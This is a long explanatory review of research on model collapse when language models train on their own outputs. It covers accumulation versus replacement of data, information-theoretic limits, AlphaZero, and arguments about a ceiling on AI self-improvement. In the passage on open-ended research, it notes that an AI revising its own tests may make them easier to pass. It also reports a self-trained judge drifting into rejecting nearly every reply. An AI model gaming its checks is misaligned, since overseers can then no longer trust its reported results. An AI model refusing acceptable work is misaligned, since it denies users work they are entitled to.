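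Whether the damage levels off seems to depend partly on which weights each generation starts from. The *Nature* curve flattened, while the single models in Hodel and West, which kept their weights from round to round, went on getting worse. Le compared the two approaches on research abstracts from 2023 to 2026, which OPT had never seen, with 30% fresh text per generation. Models that restarted from the pretrained weights levelled off, giving rare words about 62% of the probability that a model trained on fresh text gave them. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights were down to about 44% and still falling. In *SIGMA* (2026), loops with inherited weights began to lose whole clusters of text around the twentieth generation, as the models' predictions became sharper and their sampling more predictable.

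But inherited weights can also help. In another of Le's experiments, models had to learn where 2,000 invented people lived, again from 30% fresh text. As long as nobody moved, models with inherited weights answered 65% of the questions correctly and restarted models 19%, because the inherited weights could accumulate facts across generations.

Fewer tests have used models with billions of parameters. *No Model Required* (2026) describes one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. Six generations of unfiltered fine-tuning made the model's phrasing more repetitive and reduced the variety of its short word sequences.

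Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, repeatedly trained eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own outputs and found that much of the fastest collapse was an artefact of the sampling software. Programs that pick words at random start from a number called a seed, which makes the result reproducible. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, setting one seed for a whole batch gives every text in the batch the same random draws. If researchers reuse that seed for the next generation of the model, the draws repeat. A phrase picked by chance then appears in many texts, training makes it more probable, and the same draws favour it again.

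With a repeated seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences in the output of StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. With a new seed for each generation, it ended at 95%, and with a separate seed for each text, it stayed above 99%. In seven of the eight models, the share fell to between 4.5% and 38% with the repeated seed but stayed at 98% or more with a separate seed for each text.

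Liu and Han found the same pattern of seeds in a published study of collapse by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the review of definitions. In the data released for one round of training Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, three quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. It is unknown how much this affected the study's conclusions. The *Nature* experiment used beam search, which doesn't draw words at random, so it can't have had this flaw.

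The loops still did harm after the flaw was removed. With separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, and after three generations the perplexity of their text, measured with GPT-2, was between a third higher and about double its starting value. The other three became incoherent. By the third generation, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B contained long runs of symbols, and two Qwen models were producing word lists and switching languages. The texts from these three models all differed from one another, so they still scored as highly diverse on the count of distinct four-word sequences.

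## How keeping earlier data changes the outcome

In most of the loops described so far, each generation trained without the data its predecessors had used. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by running the same loop twice, once replacing the earlier data at each generation and once adding to it.

### The same loop with and without deletion

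The researchers pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data came from models. Each trained model then generated a new dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it. In the main runs, the researchers trained each model for a single pass over the data and sampled at temperature 1.

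The published losses correspond to these perplexities on held-out stories (a dash means no reported value):

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulating | Generation 4, replacing | Generation 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 | – |
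| Llama 2, 125 million | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | – |

Every model got worse when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, but none did when the new data was added to it. Sampling at a low temperature made the models much worse when data was replaced but had little effect when it accumulated, at least on this average measure.

Accumulating data also gives later models more text to train on, which could explain the gap by itself. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues discarded the old data but had the newest model write as much text as the accumulated pool would have held. By the fourth generation, the 9-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 8.8, better than the 10.9 from ordinary replacement but still well above the starting value of 6.2. Dataset size therefore explains only part of the gap.

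Under accumulation, later models also trained for longer because their datasets were larger, so the fall in perplexity doesn't show that the generated stories taught them anything new. In a run on a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered perplexity from 12.9 to 9.8 by the fourth generation. Three passes over the original fifth, with no generated text, lowered it to 7.3.

Results were similar for a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Over eight generations, its error stayed roughly constant when data accumulated. When new data replaced the old, the error jumped in the first synthetic generation and then changed little.

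The image test was less favourable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into short codes and learn to rebuild them, on photographs of faces. With replacement, the models ended up producing a single type of face. With accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses became rare. The paper's description of the experiment says that accumulation "significantly slows" collapse, but its abstract says that accumulation avoids collapse, which is too strong for this case.

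### Why the error stops growing

Linear regression shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of d features plus random noise with variance σ², and a model estimates the weights from T examples. The fitted model then produces new outcomes for the same examples, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already worked out the test error for replacing, not counting the noise that no model could predict. After n generations it is

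error (replacing) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Gerstgrasser and colleagues adapted the argument to accumulation and got

error (accumulating) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d/(T − d − 1) × π²/6

The proof is short. Let w_n be the weights that generation n learns, and let z_n be the error that the noise in the newest batch would cause if a model trained on that batch alone. With replacing, w_n = w_n₋₁ + z_n, so every generation adds its error at full strength. With accumulating, the model fits n batches of equal size, and its weights are the average of what the batches would give separately. The older n − 1 batches average to w_n₋₁, because the previous model came from exactly those batches. The new batch alone would give w_n₋₁ + z_n. So

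w_n = [(n − 1) × w_n₋₁ + (w_n₋₁ + z_n)] / n = w_n₋₁ + z_n/n

The new error has a weight of 1/n, which becomes 1/n² when squared. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The control for dataset size has a counterpart here. If generation n trains on n × T examples, all from the latest model, the extra examples average out some of the noise, but no older data hold the estimate in place. The sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like log n. With σ²d/(T − d − 1) = 0.1, the three schemes compare as follows:

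| Scheme | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | grows like n |
| Replacing with ever larger datasets | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 | grows like log n |
| Accumulating | 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.163 | stays below 0.165 |

Even though the error is bounded, every later model in this loop is worse than the first, which was trained only on real data. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for the simpler task of estimating an average, where the same factor of π²/6 appears for almost any distribution. If no new real data arrive, a learner does better by ignoring the synthetic data and using only the original sample.

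The bound also depends on the errors being random. If each model's output is off by a small amount b in the same direction, the algebra above gives a total shift under accumulation of b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which has no upper limit. But it grows very slowly, reaching 4.2b after 100 generations, compared with 99b for replacing. Such a consistent bias may be why the face generators kept getting slowly worse.

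In 2025, Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir studied how general the result is. According to Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, they showed that accumulation avoids collapse only under regularity conditions, which are technical assumptions that rule out badly behaved models. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, add that for a fixed batch size, Barzilai and Shamir's guarantee covers only a limited number of generations.

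Zhang and Chen study a case where accumulation can fail. Statisticians who have thousands of candidate variables often keep only those most strongly related to the outcome and fit a model to them. When models are trained in a loop, the outcomes they generate can change which variables look relevant. If a relevant variable ranks below irrelevant ones in the pooled data, collecting more of the same data makes the wrong ranking more certain, and no later model can use the dropped variable. Accumulation helps when the relevant variables still rank ahead in the pooled data.

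### Smaller returns to more data

Two papers by Dohmatob's group are often cited against the optimistic reading of accumulation. Both are about how much a model gains from more training data once some of that data is synthetic.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, start with a model that simply memorises facts. Fact number i comes up with a probability proportional to i^(−β), so a few facts are very common and most are rare. The model answers correctly if it has seen the fact before. With T real examples, its error falls in proportion to T^(−(1 − 1/β)), which is a scaling law of the usual kind. Now suppose that a generator leaves out every fact beyond rank k, because it never saw those facts or because its sampling settings exclude them. A model trained on its output has an error of about

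T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

up to constant factors. The second term doesn't depend on T. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the missing facts account for about 2.4% of real questions, and the model will get those wrong however much synthetic data it reads. More data stop helping after roughly k^β examples, which is about 32,000 here.

Adding real data eventually ends the plateau. If a share π of the examples is real, the error starts falling again after about k^β/π examples, or about 1.6 million with 2% real data. From then on, it falls at the original rate, but only with the number of real examples. The synthetic examples help only while real data are scarce, because they cover the common facts.

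Dohmatob and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the language model Llama2-7B on Wikipedia text. The first generated dataset was still useful for training, but the second was much less useful. Mixing in 2% of the original data greatly reduced the damage. The theory fits text only loosely, because it assumes that every question has one right answer. When a text could continue in many ways, a model trained on a mixture of original and generated data learns the mixture's probabilities, which differ from those of real text.

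That problem is central to Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their regression model, synthetic answers come from a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how far those answers are from the true ones. If a share p of n examples is synthetic, the test error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks only the first term, which leaves a floor on the error. The paper's best-known claim is that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, in the sense that larger training sets stop helping. This is correct, but the floor can be very low. With σ² = c² = 1 and d = 100, a synthetic share of 10% gives a floor of 0.01, which equals the ordinary learning error at 10,000 examples. At a 1% share the floor is 0.0001, and the ordinary learning error falls to that level only at a million examples.

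Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the floor unless their weight shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Small networks trained on handwritten digits reached plateaus like the predicted ones. In tests with GPT-2 on children's stories, synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data, and Dohmatob and colleagues expected this to lead to plateaus eventually. When they trained on synthetic stories alone, deeper models did better at first, but shallower ones overtook them beyond about 30 billion tokens.

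All of this is consistent with the π²/6 bound. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare each model with the first one and find that the error never gets much higher. Dohmatob and colleagues use a model trained on the same amount of real data as their baseline, and find that the error stops falling. In the example with a starting error of 0.1, accumulation keeps the error below 0.165 forever, but a hundred batches of real data would have reduced it to about 0.001. Someone who expected the growing dataset to produce that improvement could reasonably call the result a failure, even though no model ever became much worse than the first.

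### How much real data is enough

Gerstgrasser and colleagues add no real data after the first round. On the web, people keep writing, and new human text arrives mixed with AI text. Turgeman and Tirer analyse this case for a Gaussian distribution. Each round adds a batch that is partly real and partly generated by the latest model, all earlier data stay in the pool, and the learner can't tell which examples are which. They prove that the error goes to zero if and only if

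Σ (new real examples in round t) / (all examples in the pool after round t) = ∞

Any fixed share of real data satisfies this when the batches are of equal size, because the terms then shrink like 1/t and their sum has no limit. The condition gives these answers for some other cases:

| What each round adds | Does the error go to zero? |
|---|---|
| Equal batches, 1% real | Yes |
| Equal batches, real share falling like 1/log t | Yes |
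| Equal batches, real share falling like 1/√t | No |
| A constant amount of real data, synthetic data growing in proportion to t | No |

The last row is the most worrying, since AI output could easily grow while human writing stays at about the same level. But the "no" in that row only means that some error remains. Turgeman and Tirer also show that the expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its value after the first round.

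Turgeman and Tirer's result for a fixed share of synthetic data differs from that of *Strong Model Collapse* because the synthetic data comes from a different source. *Strong Model Collapse* finds that any fixed share leaves a floor under the error, but it assumes a generator that stays equally wrong as the dataset grows. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the generator is the latest model, so its output improves as the model does. The regression formula behaves the same way if the model's own previous error replaces c². The error then settles at (σ²d/n)/(1 − p²), which goes to zero as n grows. With half the data synthetic, the error is a third higher than with real data only.

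Convergence can still be very slow. Turgeman and Tirer, like Amin and colleagues, find that if at most half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error of an estimated average after t rounds falls like 1/t, as it would with clean data. If the synthetic share α is higher, the error falls like t^(−2(1 − α)). At 90% synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for clean data.

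In classification, standard training can fail to ever correct an early error. Amin and colleagues consider a rare type of example that makes up 1/n of the data, where n is the number of examples per round. The first round has about a 37% chance of missing it, in which case the first model has to guess its label and may guess wrong. If it does, each new example of this type in later rounds gets the wrong label from the model with probability α and the right one from real data with probability 1 − α. Standard training learns whichever label is more common so far. If α is above one half, there is a positive chance that the wrong labels stay in the majority forever. For α = 0.75, if the two counts are level, there is a 50% chance that the wrong labels take the lead with the next example and never lose it. The lasting error is small on average because the example is rare.

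This weakness comes from treating all examples alike, and Amin and colleagues give a method that avoids it. A label that contradicts the previous model's prediction can't have come from that model, so it must be real. By learning from these disagreements, their algorithm brings the error to zero for any synthetic share below 100%. The method requires knowing that share and having access to the earlier models, and it assumes that real labels are never wrong. The result therefore mainly shows that the limit isn't fundamental, rather than providing a practical way to train language models.

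Some loops discard old data but add fresh real data each round. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) finds that when diffusion models are trained this way, an error made m generations ago counts only (1 − α)^(2m) times as much as a new one, where α is now the share of fresh data. With 10% fresh data, an error has lost 88% of its effect after ten generations. With 50%, it has lost 99.9% after five. But each round also adds new errors, and if these don't shrink, the model never fully returns to the real distribution. In a simulation with a simple ten-dimensional distribution, the output had spread out noticeably after 20 generations at 10% fresh data but remained stable at 90%.

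When several models learn from each other, a model can collapse even if most of its training data is real. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* defines collapse as an error that grows without limit relative to training on the same amount of real data. In two of its examples, the models discard old data each round. In the first, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on real data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth collapses even if 99% of its data is real, because the error in the other 1% grows without limit. In the second, one of five models never updates. If that model starts learning from a model trained on its output, all five collapse, including one that also receives real data.

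### Which scheme resembles practice

Schaeffer and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, argue that developers don't delete their data after each model. They point out that Meta's training sets grew more than tenfold between Llama 1 and Llama 3. This growth doesn't prove that Meta kept the old text, but a company that expects to run short of usable human text has little reason to discard it. Full replacement is therefore best understood as a worst case.

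Gerstgrasser and colleagues call their setting "maximally pessimistic" because synthetic text enters the pool without any control. Nobody filters the text and no new human writing arrives, but the setting is mild in one way, because each generation adds only as much text as the original set held, so the newest model's share of the pool keeps shrinking. They mention an earlier image experiment by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation, apparently only when each round added twice as many images as the whole pool contained. Even if a developer keeps all the earlier text, the human share of the training set falls if the developer draws a fixed-size sample from a pool that is increasingly synthetic.

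Alemohammad and colleagues think that accumulation only delays the decline. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that models will realistically be trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data, and that collapse in this case is worse than earlier work suggested. The evidence is stronger for their concern that additional data will bring smaller gains than for an inevitable decline. A laboratory that keeps its human text and adds more has little reason to expect its next model to be worse than the current one, but each additional trillion tokens may improve its models less than the old scaling laws predicted.

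## The argument from collapse to a ceiling on self-improvement

The experiments and theorems so far are about models getting worse, or improving more slowly than they would on clean data. The ceiling claim goes further, because it rules out improvement past the human data. The most explicit argument from collapse to a ceiling is in *Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026). In the February 2026 version, Zenil claimed to prove that a model collapses when the share of external signal in its training goes to zero, and that an autonomous system must end up in this state. By September, the paper had dropped both claims.

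Spelled out, the original argument runs as follows:

1. A model that trains to reproduce its own output gains nothing from it, and sampling errors make it worse.
2. External signal can correct these errors, but if its share goes to zero, the model collapses.
3. If an AI improves itself autonomously, its share of external signal goes to zero.
4. Nothing inside the loop can replace the missing signal, because processing data cannot create information.
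5. So AI cannot improve itself beyond what it got from human data.

The argument fails mainly because it assumes that an AI working without people gets no external signal. The point about information is a theorem, but the limit it sets is much too weak to support the argument's conclusion.

### What a model gains by imitating itself

Suppose a model has the output distribution Q, and developers train a successor R on samples from it. The successor's average loss is

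E[−log R(x)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the first model's output, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero only when they are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the first model.

If the first model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, so does the copy. With finite samples, the figure drifts. In the counting loop described earlier, it has a 60% chance of ending at 100% and a 40% chance of ending at 0%. Over many such questions, the average accuracy stays at 60%, so the model becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate.

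This applies only when developers train on the outputs as they come. If they keep each output x with a probability proportional to some weight w(x), the best successor is instead

Q_w(x) = w(x) × Q(x) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With a weight of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, accuracy on the question goes from 60% to 100%. The training is still imitation, and the improvement comes entirely from the weights. Zenil and colleagues therefore count whatever sets the weights as part of the learning system. That seems right, but it means that the result about self-imitation covers only loops in which nobody selects.

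They illustrate the difference with a small experiment. A learner has to identify a hidden rule that generates zeros and ones, out of 11,250 possible rules. It starts with eight bits of the sequence and adds one bit in each of 14 rounds:

| Where each new bit comes from | Accuracy on later bits | Correct rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
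| The true sequence, where the learner is least certain | 100% | 100% |

In all three conditions, the learner's rule agreed perfectly with all the evidence it had accepted, so internal consistency could not show whether the rule was right. The researchers call the source of the true bits a verifier, but it only supplies correct data, so the experiment mostly shows that a learner with new data does better than one without. Identifying one rule among 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits of information, and the fastest learner had about 13 bits when it succeeded.

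### When the share of external signal goes to zero

The claim about a vanishing share is easy to check in a simple model. Let P be the distribution that the model should learn, and let a_t be the weight of external signal in round t. Each new model is a mixture:

Q_t₊₁ = a_t × P + (1 − a_t) × Q_t

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q_t₊₁ − P = (1 − a_t) × (Q_t − P)

so after T rounds, the initial error has shrunk by the factor (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_T). What happens to this product depends on how fast the weights fall. With a_t = 1/(t + 1), it is

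1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

which goes to zero although a_t does too. With a_t = 1/(t + 1)², it is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), so half of the initial error never goes away.

| Weight of external signal in round t | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50% | 50% |

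As long as no single round is entirely external, the error vanishes if and only if the sum of the weights grows without bound. Turgeman and Tirer's condition for growing pools of data has a similar form. A vanishing share therefore doesn't imply collapse, and the later version of the paper corrects the claim that it does.

The correction needs its own condition because real training sets are finite. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still goes to zero if N_t × a_t also grows without limit, where N_t is the number of training examples in round t and the product is the average number of external examples in that round. In their example, a round with 10,000 examples includes about 100 external ones, and a round with a million includes about 1,000. The external share falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the amount of external data grows tenfold.

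The February claim is correct if the training set stays the same size. Suppose every round has N examples. Sampling removes a fraction 1/N of the model's expected diversity (the chance that two random draws differ), and the external signal, whose share is a_t, can add back at most 2a_t. Diversity therefore ends up no higher than about 2N × a_t, which goes to zero with a_t. The amount of external signal matters more than its share. With 1,000 examples per round and a_t = 1/(t + 1), the model gets less than one external example per round, on average, after the thousandth round.

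### Autonomy and isolation

Zenil's inference that an autonomous AI's share of external signal must vanish contradicts a definition in the same February version, which counts verifier-approved outputs as external signal. By that definition, an AI that trains only on its own checked proofs has an external share of 100% without any human input. Some of the coverage omitted this definition. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*, for example, said that models constantly need human-generated data.

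The later version distinguishes autonomy from isolation. A system is isolated to the extent that its training targets, its evidence and the evaluations of its work all come from the same family of models. An AI that ran its own experiments and read its own instruments could work without people and still not be isolated. Zenil and colleagues also point out that some external signals can't be expressed as a percentage. A proof checker contributes no training text, but it can reject every proof a model writes.

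They keep a narrower thesis, that a system does not improve just by matching its own distribution. To improve itself, it also needs something that proposes changes and something outside its control that tests them. They call this combination symbolic model synthesis, a term that would also cover a neural network that proposed and tested explicit models. They give no date or probability for superhuman AI.

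The thesis would be refuted by a system that learns only to match its own output distribution and still keeps making externally confirmed discoveries in changing fields. Given the equation for self-imitation, that could happen only by luck. The thesis is therefore probably true, but it rules out little of what AI developers do, since they rarely train a model on unselected output in the hope of improving it.

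The second correction concerns an information limit known as the data-processing inequality. The February version included a proposition that a learner can escape this limit by preferring explanations in the form of short programs. The later version states that nothing escapes it.

### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Let X be some fact about the world, D the training data and Z the trained model. If the model learned about X only through the data, then

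I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

The proof splits the same quantity in two ways:

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

Once the data are known, the model adds no information about X, so I(X; Z | D) is zero. I(X; D | Z) can't be negative, and the inequality follows.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to training loops. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, information about X can't increase from round to round. With an external signal S, the limit becomes

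I(X; Z_t₊₁) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

so the loop can gain at most what the signal reveals beyond what the model already had.

For some questions this is a hard limit. Suppose nobody has tested whether a new compound is toxic, and all existing data leave the odds at 50:50. If a model writes a million pages about the compound, a successor trained on them will still have only a 50:50 chance of being right. Random sampling doesn't help, because the randomness is unrelated to the compound.

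Li and colleagues also describe collapse as the predicted outcome of such a closed loop. This overstates the inequality, which also allows information to stay constant. The losses come from finite samples and imperfect training.

The inequality limits information, but a model can become more skilled without gaining any. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the correct answer on each of many yes-or-no questions. If it answers by sampling, it gets 60% right. A program that always picks the model's more probable answer gets all of them right, without any new information. If the more probable answers were wrong, the same program would lower accuracy to zero, so this works only where the model already gives the correct answer the higher probability.

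A more important reason is that computation takes effort. The product of two large prime numbers determines both of them, so anyone who knows the product has all the information about its factors. Finding them can still take longer than anyone is able to wait. Zenil and colleagues give a simpler example, a list of n entries in which exactly one is a 1 and the rest are 0. The list contains the full log₂ n bits about where the 1 is, but someone who has time to read only b entries gets, on average,

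log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

A reader can get more information from the same list by doing more work. With 1,024 entries, the list holds 10 bits, and reading half of it gives 5.5 bits on average. There is a 50% chance of finding the 1, which gives all 10 bits. Otherwise, the reader has only halved the number of places where it could be, which gives 1 bit.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a theory around this difference. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Unlike Shannon's information, it can increase when a computer processes existing data. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules and the starting grid. A limited one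 can't simulate every step, so it benefits from learning the patterns that emerge, such as shapes that travel across the grid. The learner may then know more than anyone put into the program that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) says that a related measure, which counts only the information a given class of models can use, violates the data-processing inequality. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns Shannon's measure.

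In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues kept the observations at 16 bits while the learners searched through longer and longer programs. At the largest search budget, the program-searching methods predicted between 64% and 75% of later bits correctly, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. Part of this advantage comes from prior knowledge, because the researchers gave the search a list of candidate rules that included the right one.

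Limited computing power also explains why proof checkers are useful. Li and colleagues list them among the best external signals, but their criterion does not easily explain why. An ideal reasoner who already knows the axioms learns nothing from a checker's verdict, so the term I(X; S | Z_t) is zero. The checker helps real models because they haven't worked out most of what the axioms imply, and checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one.

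### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is the clearest case of a system that learned what the rules it was given only implied. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it started from random play, knowing only the rules of each game, and trained entirely on games it played against itself. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and it beat a world-champion program in each.

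AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, and an estimate v of the final result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the program explores hundreds of positions that could follow. The network suggests which moves to look at, and the rules determine which are legal and when a game is over.
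2. The search produces new move probabilities, π, based on how often it chose to explore each move. The program plays according to these.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. The program adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters.

The term −Σ π log p is the same kind of loss that language models use in pretraining, so the network is imitating, but it imitates the search's probabilities π rather than its own p. If the network gives a high probability to a move that loses the queen three moves later, the search can find the loss and lower the move's probability. The network then learns to avoid such moves without searching, which improves the next search because it starts from better suggestions.

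The rules of a game like chess determine the best possible result from every position, though no computer could work them all out. A network trained to play the game therefore adds no information about good play, in Shannon's sense, to what the rules already contain. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show that this measure is a poor fit for what people mean by learning. The rules and the training algorithm are short, but the program they produce is large and plays better than any human.

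AlphaZero is a counterexample to the general claim that AI cannot surpass human data by training on its own outputs. It trained on no human games, so human data can't have set the limit on its play. The claim would be untestable if human-written rules counted as containing all good play.

*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. The training method did carry over between games, but it needs a perfect simulator of the task that takes almost no compute to run, and an indisputable result at the end. Self-play also provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. In mathematics and programming, proof checkers and test suites provide something like an indisputable result, but somebody has to come up with suitable problems, and a test suite can miss errors.

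Practical work in the physical world is further from AlphaZero's setting. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Developers of these cars also relied on repeated cycles of practice and improvement, but the process took decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each cycle can run.

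In open-ended research, the standard of success can change. Zenil and colleagues contrast chess, where the score is fixed, with science, where a researcher has to decide what to measure and which experiment would distinguish between two theories. If an AI also revises its own tests, it may inadvertently make them easier to pass.

### Tasks without a reliable check

Li and colleagues trained a model to judge replies to users by first working out what the user implicitly wanted, such as a short answer, and then deciding whether the reply complied. They did not give it the right criteria, so it had to supply its own. They then trained it repeatedly on its own earlier judgments. Its acceptance rate fell with every round until it was rejecting nearly everything, although the replies it judged stayed the same and each criticism looked reasonable. This is a brief report from ongoing work and gives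 no figures, so it shows only that such drift can occur.

Their remedy is to keep the judge fixed while the other model learns. This stops the drift, but the judge may still lack information. If it was trained on the same data as the other model, it can't establish facts that those data don't determine, though it may retain information that the other model has lost in training.

A different language model may not be an independent judge either. Zenil and colleagues had 26 models predict sequences of digits and examined the part of their predictions that no mixture of simple rules could explain. This part correlated more strongly within model families (0.47) than across them (0.29). The researchers call the finding exploratory, and predicting digits is very different from judging essays or business plans. Still, the correlation across families was well above zero, so models from different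 developers may share some mistakes.

One version of the ceiling argument still holds. If existing data don't settle a question and no available test can distinguish better answers from worse, training on model outputs won't settle it. Progress is then limited by the supply of data from outside the model, though those data needn't be human writing.

The dispute is then about how much outside data an AI needs and how quickly it can get that data. Transformer, a publication about AI, interviewed people on both sides. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects the need for data to slow progress considerably. Much of the relevant knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough recordings,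 and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects delays like this to add up to years.

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, says the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. Exercises in resisting attacks on AI systems, for example, require skilled attackers, who are in limited supply. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. Sceptics also argue that models can't represent messy real-world settings well enough to generate realistic data about them until they have been trained on such data.

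Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks that AI will find ways to learn from much less data. A teenager learns to drive in around 20 hours, which is many orders of magnitude less driving data than Waymo needed for its cars. If AI found a learning algorithm that efficient, it could train mostly on synthetic data and use a few real examples to confirm that its skills carried over.

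The driving example shows that far more efficient learning is possible, but it overstates the teenager's efficiency, because the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The teenager also still needs the 20 hours. Davidson's argument is strongest for skills that share a lot with what a model already knows, while Reed's is strongest where the data don't exist yet, since no learning algorithm can extract the result of a study that nobody has done. Neither side is defending a ceiling. Both expect AI to get past the bottleneck eventually, and they disagree mostly about whether it will take months or many years.

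### Better training data and better research

An AI can also improve its successor without writing any of its training data. Suppose it invents a better training algorithm, and developers use it to train the next model on the same human text. None of the first model's output is in the training set, so the results on collapse don't apply. The data-processing inequality still applies, but it only limits the new model's information about the world to what the text contains. A better algorithm can get closer to that limit.

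This kind of research also has an external signal. Developers can train a small model with the new algorithm and measure how well it predicts unseen human text. The AI that proposed the algorithm has no influence on that text. However, each test takes computing time, and a model can predict text well without being good at tasks that are hard to check.

Reed's objection applies here too, because AI research involves skills that are hard to learn from existing data. Transformer mentions research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Those who expect fast progress reply that much of AI research is code, which computers can test, and that AI companies already employ the experts who could provide the rest.

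Another argument for a limit doesn't depend on data. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that self-improving AI faces a similar threshold, which a system can cross only if it can simulate and evaluate its own workings. They find no convincing example of a system that gets better at improving itself, rather than just better at tasks. Even programs that rewrite parts of their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on external benchmarks to measure whether a change helped.

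They present the threshold as a hypothesis, and a system's reliance on a benchmark isn't evidence for the threshold, because a benchmark is an external signal that a system can keep using however capable it becomes. An AI researcher also doesn't obviously need a complete description of itself. Human engineers built AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than they do, without knowing in detail how their own brains work.

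## How a verifier turns faulty outputs into useful training data

A model that imitates everything its predecessor wrote can at best match it. If a verifier rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, the remaining data contain a larger share of right answers than the predecessor's full output, so a model trained on them can improve on the predecessor. How much it improves depends on how often the predecessor produces good answers and how well the verifier identifies them.

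### Good answers that the model doesn't prefer

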